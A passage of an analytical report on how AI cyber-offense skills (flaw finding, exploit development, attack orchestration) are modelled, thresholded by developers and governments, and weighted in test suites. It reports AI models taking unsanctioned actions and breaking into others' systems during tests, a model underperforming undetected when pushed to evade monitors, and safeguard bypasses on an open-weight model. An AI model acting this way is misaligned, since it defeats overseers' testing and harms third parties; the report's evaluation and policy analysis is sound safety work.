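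Errors compound because the formula multiplies the quantities together. If the simulated experts underestimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack by half each, their estimate of harm would be an eighth of the correct figure. The human experts estimated a much larger total increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other, which could make their estimates look more certain than they are. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

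Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to tackle first. That is reasonable within the ransomware scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because eight of the nine rely on simulated experts whose errors may differ between kinds of attack.

The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. The experts may have considered real flaws better evidence than competition puzzles. But the BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty, in which case we would expect a steeper rise anyway.

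### Worms and power grids

Two reports from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examine rarer but larger attacks, and they reach different conclusions about the bottleneck.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modelled worms that destroy or lock data. They identify the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. Most of the experts and forecasters they surveyed agreed that developing these exploits was much harder than the other work involved, often by a factor of ten or more.

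A 2017 leak is unusually direct evidence for this. In April of that year, a group called the Shadow Brokers published advanced exploits developed by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

This leak is close to the experiment we would want, because the supply of exploits rose suddenly while attackers' other skills presumably changed little. But it is only one case. It also supplied the flaws and the exploits together, so we can't tell whether attackers had lacked the ability to find such flaws or to exploit them.

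The assumption that the factors are independent also fails for worms, because a more reliable exploit raises both the chance of success and the damage per attack. If a worm starts on 100 machines and each infected machine infects 0.5 others on average, it will reach about 200 machines in total. At 0.9, it will reach about 1,000, and above 1 it will keep growing until it runs short of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it. Modest improvements to an exploit can therefore greatly increase the harm.

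Survey respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti's model suggests that the same scenario would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone.

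These are rough estimates from 17 to 21 people per round, who assumed that anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards. They broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed on important factors behind it, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm. Capability scores don't measure that willingness, which supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's general argument.

The survey also predates Mythos Preview's jump in exploit development. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

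GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. This would require a week-long blackout for about 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The report found no narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers would need many different abilities and would have to coordinate them against dozens or hundreds of targets. These requirements are closer to campaign orchestration than to finding flaws or writing exploits, but they also include specialised knowledge that no exploit benchmark or office-network range tests.

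The two results are compatible because a worm's developers do the difficult work once, and the program repeats it on each machine. Attackers of a power grid face different equipment and defenders in many places, so a single excellent exploit would help them much less. Skill may not limit the most capable governments at all, since they may already be able to carry out such an attack and refrain because they fear retaliation.

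### Newer estimates and the missing defenders

SaferAI's benchmark evidence soon became outdated. The best model solved 55% of Cybench when Murray and colleagues ran their study, but Anterola and colleagues report that scores had reached about 93% by July 2026. Anterola's team therefore based its own cyber risk model mainly on The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step range.

By one estimate, offering the public a model that can sometimes complete this range would add well over $1 billion a year in expected harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public service would give them. This implies that ordinary public access would add about $67 billion a year, or 13% of the $500 billion baseline.

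Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for attack numbers, success rates and access. They also assume that each successful attack does the same amount of damage, which would be a poor assumption for worms. They measure capability mainly by whether a whole attack is completed, so we can't use their estimate to judge whether orchestration matters more than the skills it relies on.

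*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) said that AI risk modeling still rested on a small number of publications, including SaferAI's. SaferAI had found little public data for checking such models, since attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

The largest gap in SaferAI's nine models is that they assume defenders don't respond as attackers adopt AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. The assumption matters most for finding flaws, because defenders do that too. A model that leaves defenders out can estimate how much finding flaws helps attackers, but it will overstate the net harm.

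Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release. Several doubted that four months would be long enough.

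## Which skills do present release and testing rules turn on?

Most AI developers' cyber rules apply when a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them, or when it can run a whole attack with little or no help. Almost none apply to finding flaws alone or writing exploits alone. No government seems to have set a separate limit for any of the three skills.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI made its decisions about Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework aims to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches a cyber level if it meets either condition in that level's row of the table.

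| Level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Running whole attacks | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before release and large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Finds zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems and writes working exploits for them, without human help | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |

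OpenAI's conditions about flaws require a model to both find flaws and develop exploits for them. A model that wrote a reliable exploit for every published flaw but never found a new one would not meet them, even though published flaws (n-days) account for more than half of the recent rise in exploited flaws that Google saw. Such a model could still reach High, because that level also covers any model that removes a bottleneck to scaling cyberattacks. To apply this broader condition, OpenAI has to know what the bottleneck is, and in the published risk models it differs from attack to attack.

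### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI explained the rating by saying that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. This explanation closely follows the Critical condition about zero-days. The published evidence concerned the same skills. It consisted of benchmark results on browser flaws and expert tests in which Astra broke into a browser and an operating system through flaws it had found. The announcement included no result from an attack on a whole organisation.

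OpenAI didn't need one, because meeting either condition is enough. But the evidence is thin even for the zero-day condition, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. One browser and one operating system are not many, though huge numbers of people depend on them. OpenAI may have had other evidence, and it presented the rating as a judgement based on the whole investigation. Reading "many" loosely is also more cautious.

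Better evidence about whole attacks came in November, when Astra repeatedly took over the UK institute's hardest range. That network had strong automated controls but no security team, so whether it counts as a hardened target is debatable.

Astra's rating was based on its ability to find and exploit flaws, but the resulting restrictions also cover running attacks. OpenAI requires the model's safeguards to stop people from using it to develop zero-day exploits or run whole attacks on hardened targets.

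### Other developers' thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. It covers the large AI companies as well as G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and Magic, a coding start-up.

| Developer | Finding and exploiting flaws | Running whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
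| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Finds new chains of zero-day exploits | Orchestrates large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| G42 | Not mentioned | Automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned separately; the rule covers any help with high-impact attacks that adds severe harm |
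| Magic | Makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert | Makes breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper |
| Meta | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | Takes over a well-protected company network automatically |
| Microsoft (top level) | Helps low-skilled people identify and exploit major flaws | Helps well-resourced experts develop and carry out new strategies against hardened targets |

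Magic's rule is the only one that a model could trigger by finding flaws alone. None of the rules has a separate condition for exploiting flaws that are already public, the skill that researchers can measure best.

The Frontier Model Forum also compared its members' rules and concluded that nearly every company treats the "discovery of zero-day exploits" as a major threshold. That phrase combines finding a flaw with writing an exploit for it. The Forum found that most frameworks cover fully or mostly automated attacks, whereas Jackson and colleagues identify a rule about automating an attack from end to end only at OpenAI and Meta. They probably differ in how they classify wording like Anthropic's, which describes a model that might orchestrate an intrusion with a person still in charge.

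Two of the companies in the table have since changed their frameworks. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework, which adds "tracked" levels (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). These require the company to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before a model reaches the critical level.

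#### What evidence triggers a rule

None of these thresholds is a benchmark score. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, including whether a model does much better than existing tools at five tasks:

- planning an attack
- discovering a zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining permissions and moving through a network
- attacking a hardened target on its own

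The list covers all three skills. It also covers malware, which most of the people Anthropic banned wanted. But the Forum says it is still unclear what combination of results should trigger a rule.

Few developers use numbers in these rules. Magic refers to a tenfold fall in cost, and Meta to flaws that would take an expert team at least a month to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a high-risk rating for a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the current version leaves this out.

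A rule can also rely on a test of the wrong skill. Meta's rule about taking over a company network relies on a model's ability to solve complex hacking-competition puzzles at a professional level. Models that do almost perfectly on short tasks still fail many long scenarios, so Meta could conclude that a model can run whole attacks before it can. That mistake would be a cautious one, but it would mean the rule depends mostly on skill at finding flaws and writing exploits.

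Jackson and colleagues criticise developers for using vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift and for concentrating on new, extreme attacks rather than common ones. They also object to comparing each new model with the previous one. If each release makes attackers 20% more productive than the last, and nobody considers 20% significant, then after eight releases attackers are 4.3 times as productive and no model has triggered the rule. When deciding which risks to track, OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing what AI makes possible with the tools that existed in 2021.

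### What the developers held back

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's ability to develop exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers' models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start. The organisations it gave access to the model used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

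So Anthropic restricted the model because it could develop exploits, and defenders with access benefited mainly from its ability to find flaws. If Anthropic had kept the model from everyone, those 10,000 flaws might have stayed open longer.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities for most users. In tests that used known tricks for getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has other safeguards that can stop requests the model doesn't refuse.

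These restrictions on users can separate kinds of work more finely than the thresholds do. Anthropic planned to block the use of its model Fable 5 for developing exploits, gaining higher permissions and moving through a network until the company could reliably limit such work to people it trusted. A developer can therefore treat the skills differently after a model triggers a rule, even if the rule combines them.

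### Why a testing gate has to come first

Putting a model in a weak test environment is not a safe way to find out whether it can escape. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's July tests. The testers learned how the models would behave on the open internet only after the models had acted there.

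A developer therefore has to impose isolation and monitoring based on earlier evidence, such as the previous model's results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out a Critical rating, more than three weeks before it confirmed one. The reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is that a poor result on some tests can rule out a dangerous skill, but a good result doesn't establish that the model has it.

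Scores can also rise quickly between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on hacking puzzles between August and November 2025. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. Security based on the August result would have been badly out of date by November.

A false alarm also does much less harm at this stage than at release, where wrongly restricting a model takes a useful tool away from defenders. For example, if stricter isolation costs a developer $5 million in delays and an escape would cost $200 million, isolation that would reliably prevent the escape is worth paying for when the chance of one is above 2.5%.

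The drawback of a "can't rule it out" rule is that it may soon apply to every new model, because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests that could have ruled a skill out. The rule would then be a permanent security standard and would no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI has already moved in this direction by requiring its new monitoring for any model at least as capable as Sol, during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) and all evaluations that involve tools.

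#### OpenAI's two-week pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools. It then checked each job before letting it resume. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into a single program or service is not enough to reach the internet.

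The trigger for the pause is not entirely clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to Astra's cyber rating and notes that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but its later account dates the pause to the aftermath of the break-in, in which Astra played no part. If that account is right, the models' behaviour contributed more to the pause than any measured skill did. OpenAI's framework had no rule for this situation, and the company now plans to revise it.

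Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be some reassurance about released models, but much less about tests, since testers often switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5.

Monitoring can also miss a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being noticed when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that the model does so unprompted, but a low score is a weak reason to relax security if the model could have produced it on purpose.

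### What governments require

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

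The American government has not published a threshold for any cyber skill, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. One official told Axios that any model "at Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. This standard compares whole models, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that matches Mythos at finding flaws but is much worse at running attacks.

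The government may have acted against Anthropic because its model could find vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research behind the action and thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the AI questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If her description is fair, the government restricted a model because of the skill that defenders use most.

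The European Commission has had stronger formal powers since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model's release but not the tests in which models have already broken into other organisations' systems. This dispute could soon need to be settled. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

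OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU's code of practice and a California law on advanced AI. It covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the *Preparedness Framework* sets for severe harm. It also lists automated discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as separate ways for AI to make attacks worse, but only as examples of a single risk called "cyber offense". Its top tier repeats the two Critical conditions and sets no separate limit for each skill.

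The same document applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. It is therefore a weaker public commitment about testing than the company's voluntary rules.

### Do release gates buy only a few months?

A similar model that anybody can download soon follows a restricted one. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about limiting Mythos moot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skill at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

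Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor users or ban them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so they have an interest in this comparison, but users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. Z.ai was also one of six companies that had promised to publish a safety framework but hadn't when Jackson and colleagues reviewed them.

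Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's view that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, which a handful of companies might otherwise leave out. This argument is reasonable, because giving selected partners early access does little for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program but isn't one of them.

The main reply to the objection is that defenders can do a lot in six months, as the 10,000 flaws found with Mythos Preview suggest. Small differences in the length of their lead can matter a great deal. Suppose defenders need three months to find a set of flaws and write fixes, after which users update half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. With a six-month lead, 12.5% of the machines are still vulnerable when attackers get a similar model, compared with 50% with a four-month lead.

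This only works if the fixes reach users quickly. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes that had not yet reached users to write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can locate a flaw from its fix, so the model doesn't need to discover it, and a rule that requires both discovery and exploitation might not cover this case.

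How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also seems to depend on the skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested at the time, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks, which include finding and exploiting flaws, and nearly seven months behind on a cyber range, which tests whole attacks. Restrictions on a model that is unusually good at running whole attacks might therefore stay useful for longer than restrictions on one that is good only at the separate parts. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and it couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked technical skill or because it was poor at sustaining a long attack.

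The objection applies to restrictions on release, but only weakly to restrictions on testing. If a developer's model might break into somebody's servers during a test, the test is no safer when a freely available model has the same skills.

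## How should a set of cyber tests weight the parts?

A developer that tests all three skills still has to turn the results into one decision, and every way of combining them involves assumptions. An average lets a high score on one skill offset a low score on another, and a suite that omits a skill gives it a weight of zero. The best weights also depend on whether the developer is deciding who may use a model or how to contain it during tests.

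### Google DeepMind's 2025 framework

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed one of the most detailed ways to choose and weight tests, which they compare to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods that people commonly buy, and the researchers want to track how much a basket of typical attacks costs an attacker as AI improves.

They first chose seven patterns of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and on Google's records of other incidents. They favoured patterns that are frequent, do serious damage and could benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two common kinds of attack on websites.

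The researchers next looked for bottlenecks among Lockheed Martin's seven attack stages. They used Mandiant's records of break-ins and asked ten attack specialists at Google about 13 very serious attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya. The specialists estimated the days and money a Google expert of average skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

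| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares malware, exploits or other tools | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on Objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
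| Command and Control | Directs the captured machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |

The researchers then selected tests of the skills behind these bottlenecks. They used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

The last step is to run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which estimates how much cheaper the AI makes the basket of attacks. Methods count for more if attackers use them often. As a rough illustration based on the cost shares above, the average attack would become about 18% cheaper if AI halved the cost of Weaponization, but only 3% cheaper if AI eliminated the cost of Installation.

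The paper gives success rates and a colour-coded map of possible savings but no overall cost score, so it doesn't show whether the last step works. The model it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could run only 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones. That result is out of date, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached Google's early-warning level for cyber skill, though not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

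Google seems to consider cost when it judges newer models. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's safety reports rated DeepThink, a stronger but more expensive mode, as no more dangerous than the ordinary model after accounting for the added cost. Such a judgement can go out of date quickly. The median cost of taking over the UK institute's Zero Energy range fell by more than half from one version of Astra to the next.

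### Do tests neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence?

Rodriguez and colleagues say that AI tests pay too little attention to reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access to a machine, for example after a restart). The company's summary, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), mentions only evasion and persistence, and says that AI can be particularly effective at both.

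Their results support this for evasion but barely for reconnaissance. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded at 40% of the evasion tasks, 11% of the reconnaissance tasks and 6% of the tasks on exploiting flaws. These percentages come from few tasks, and the researchers suggest the model did well at evasion partly because those tasks needed fewer long, exact commands.

Among the neglected skills, reconnaissance accounted for an estimated 19% of the cost of an average attack, so leaving it out would be a serious omission. Installation, the stage where attackers usually set up persistence, accounted for an estimated 3%. Evasion has no stage of its own, so the specialists couldn't estimate its cost separately.

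The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least one developer whose outside testers had already examined evasion. But *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most public benchmarks stop once the agent has got in. Its 203 tasks start on a machine the attacker already controls. The testers then cancel the agent's original access, restart programs or reboot the machine, and check whether the agent still has a way in. Five leading models, all run with the same supporting software, succeeded on 28–42% of the tasks. On 128 tasks with security controls switched on, the rate fell to 5.5–13.3%.

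So the criticism was fair for persistence, and researchers have started to act on it, but not every developer has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, says the company assesses offensive cyber skill by testing autonomous vulnerability discovery.

### Five ways to choose the weights

If every part gets equal weight, each skill's share of the score depends on how the tester divides up an attack. If the parts are discovery, exploit development and orchestration, finding and exploiting flaws gets two thirds of the weight. If the parts are ATT&CK's 15 tactics, the same work falls mostly under Resource Development and gets about a fifteenth. Counting every benchmark equally gives the most weight to the skill with the most benchmarks, which in Epoch AI's index is exploit development.

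Weighting by prevalence bases the tests on what attackers do, but it favours past attacks over rare, severe ones. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 small ransomware attacks a year that cost $50,000 each, and a worm does $10 billion of damage once every ten years. The worm accounts for about 95% of the average yearly damage but only about 0.01% of attacks, so tests weighted by prevalence would practically ignore the skills needed to build one.

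Google DeepMind partly avoids this problem by also considering severity when it chooses attack patterns. But its data on AI use, like Anthropic's study of banned accounts, show only what people asked earlier, weaker models to do.

Weighting the parts by expected damage, using the formula from published risk models, would account for the damage the worm could do. But the weights would then depend heavily on guesses about rare events. If the worm occurs once in 100 years instead of once in ten, its share of the damage falls from 95% to 67%, and no one has enough data to tell which frequency is right.

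A bottleneck weighting gives the most weight to the steps where better AI would help attackers most, which the Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to look for. But the bottleneck moves as AI makes some steps easier. If AI cut the cost of Weaponization by 90%, that stage would fall from 36% of the total cost to about 5%, while Reconnaissance would rise from 19% to 28%. A suite with the old weights would still weight Weaponization heavily, even though it was no longer a bottleneck.

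One unusual case can also distort the estimate. In the Google survey, Actions on Objectives cost an average of $525,000, but $16,500 when the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded. A developer can also promise to test bottlenecks without saying how it will find them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for this.

Finally, testers can give the most weight to tests that still separate the best models. This is sensible for ranking models but can be badly wrong for deciding whether to release them. If every new model can write reliable exploits, a test of that skill no longer separates them, even though they are all dangerous. Irregular's evasion tasks hardly separated Astra from Sol, but evasion could still decide whether an attack on a well-guarded company succeeds.

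Choosing how to weight AI models' test scores always requires judgement, and different weights can produce substantially different rankings. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) warns of the same problems in its comparison of ways to score software flaws.

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing fixed cut-offs with Bayesian networks, which link factors such as a model's skills and the state of defences through probabilities. This lets the effect of one skill depend on another, which a weighted average can't do. For example, better exploits might raise the chance of a damaging attack by 20 percentage points for someone who can run the rest of the attack, but by only one point for someone who can't. But a network needs many more estimates. Even with three skills at two levels each, someone has to estimate the chance of success for eight combinations, and most of those estimates would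 come from experts.

### Three invented models

How a rule combines the scores can matter as much as the weights. In this invented example, each model has a score from 0 to 1 for each skill, and the developer restricts any model whose combined score reaches 0.55. The either-or score is the model's orchestration score or the lower of its discovery and exploit development scores, whichever is higher.

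| Model | Discovery | Exploit development | Orchestration | Mean | Weakest | Strongest | Either-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean stops only B. It treats the skills as interchangeable, although finding more flaws doesn't make up for being unable to use them. C passes because its other skills are mediocre, even though it would greatly help a criminal who already has stolen passwords.

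A rule based on the weakest score stops none of the models. It assumes that the model gets no help and that every attack needs all three skills. The second assumption is wrong even for a model acting alone, because it can use a published exploit or a password that somebody left online, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A rule based on the strongest score stops all three models, on the assumption that a skilled partner will supply whatever a model lacks. That assumption is realistic for a government's hacking team. But the rule would also restrict A, which finds flaws well but does little else, and so might help defenders much more than attackers.

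The either-or rule stops B and C. It assumes that an attacker who gets a new exploit from the model can run the rest of the attack, and that one whose model can run the attack can find a way in. It also assumes that nobody will turn the flaws A finds into exploits. OpenAI's own either-or rule makes a similar assumption.

That last assumption gets weaker as more models become available, because the helper can be another model. If B is already public, an attacker can use A to find flaws and B to exploit them. The pair scores 0.9 for finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 0.6 for B alone, even though A passed the gate. Testers who examine each model separately would miss this increase.

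Experiments in which people work with an AI assistant can also underestimate what they could do by handing it the whole task. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people with AI assistance did not do significantly better at hacking challenges than people without it. RAND then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20. Newer models may explain part of the difference. Jackson and colleagues also point out that developers' thresholds often don't say whether they assume a novice or an expert user.

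The table also assumes that 0.55 means the same thing for each skill. Real tests don't share a scale, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating them as separate pieces of evidence. The different scales are a serious problem for the mean. The either-or rule is easier to fix because it can have a separate cut-off for each skill. The developer would then restrict a model if orchestration passes its cut-off, or if discovery and exploit development both pass theirs.

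### What can change a score's meaning

#### Token budgets

Model C's mean was less than 0.02 below the cut-off. If a longer run raised its orchestration score from 0.8 to 0.9, its mean would rise to 0.57 and the developer would have to restrict it, even though the model hadn't changed.

The real effects of token budgets can be larger. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. About 8% of the institute's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it examined on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores underestimate what the models can do.

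A low token limit restricts a whole attack more than a short exploit task, so it reduces the influence of orchestration even if the official weights are equal. It also favours older models, which gain less from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success rises with computing power instead of a single score.

Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, counting failed attempts. This figure usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. Its lowest point is a good estimate of what an attack would cost a careful attacker. A government willing to spend far more could still succeed at tasks that look uneconomic.

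#### Saturation and contamination

Sol scored 93% on CVE-Bench and 83.6% on CyberGym, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), but 25% on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 35% with six. If the three scores were averaged, a stronger model's lead over Sol would come mostly from ExploitGym, because Sol's scores on the other two leave little room for improvement.

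David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He wants harder tests that cover longer attacks and measure the effort they take. Armadin would benefit from that change because it sells AI attack testing, but the scores support him.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* proposes using real, current software to keep tests hard. The company estimates each task's difficulty before the test, gives credit for partial progress, and checks the estimates against models' results. It also separates tasks that require a new flaw from tasks that use a known one. A task can change from the first kind to the second. If a model finds a flaw in June and the flaw becomes public in August, then by September the same task mostly tests exploit development. Irregular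 therefore compares models only if they take the same version of the test at the same time.

Secret tests are another way to avoid contamination. The US government plans to use a classified benchmarking process for advanced models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the think tank IAPS pointed out that the executive order behind it doesn't say which factors will decide whether a model is covered. It is reasonable to keep the tasks secret, but outsiders need to know the weights to check whether the government is measuring the right skill.

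#### Safeguards and refusals

A model can fail a test because it refuses to try. Google DeepMind (2026) used undisclosed flaws in Chrome to compare its models with competitors', but the competitors' versions later than Opus 4.6 refused the tasks. A low score in such a test would be weak evidence of low skill.

Leaving out the refused tasks causes a different problem, because it can change which setup scores higher. In CyberPersistBench, Sol succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks with the standard supporting software and 44.8% with OpenAI's own coding tool. But Chen and colleagues excluded 22 tasks that the tool's safety rules had blocked in all three attempts. If those count as failures, the second score falls to 39.9%. With the tool, the model therefore does slightly better if the question is what it can do, but slightly worse if the question is what a user can get from it.

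Supporting software affects scores even when nothing gets blocked. Reflection tested Beam with its own public software, which it had not adapted for cybersecurity, so an attacker who adapted it might get better results.

### Should release and testing use different weights?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses single-skill challenges to measure how much a model could help a person, and whole attacks to measure what it could do alone. This distinction is a useful start, but it doesn't match the two decisions exactly. Criminals can also let an agent run a whole attack, so tests of autonomy matter for release as well.

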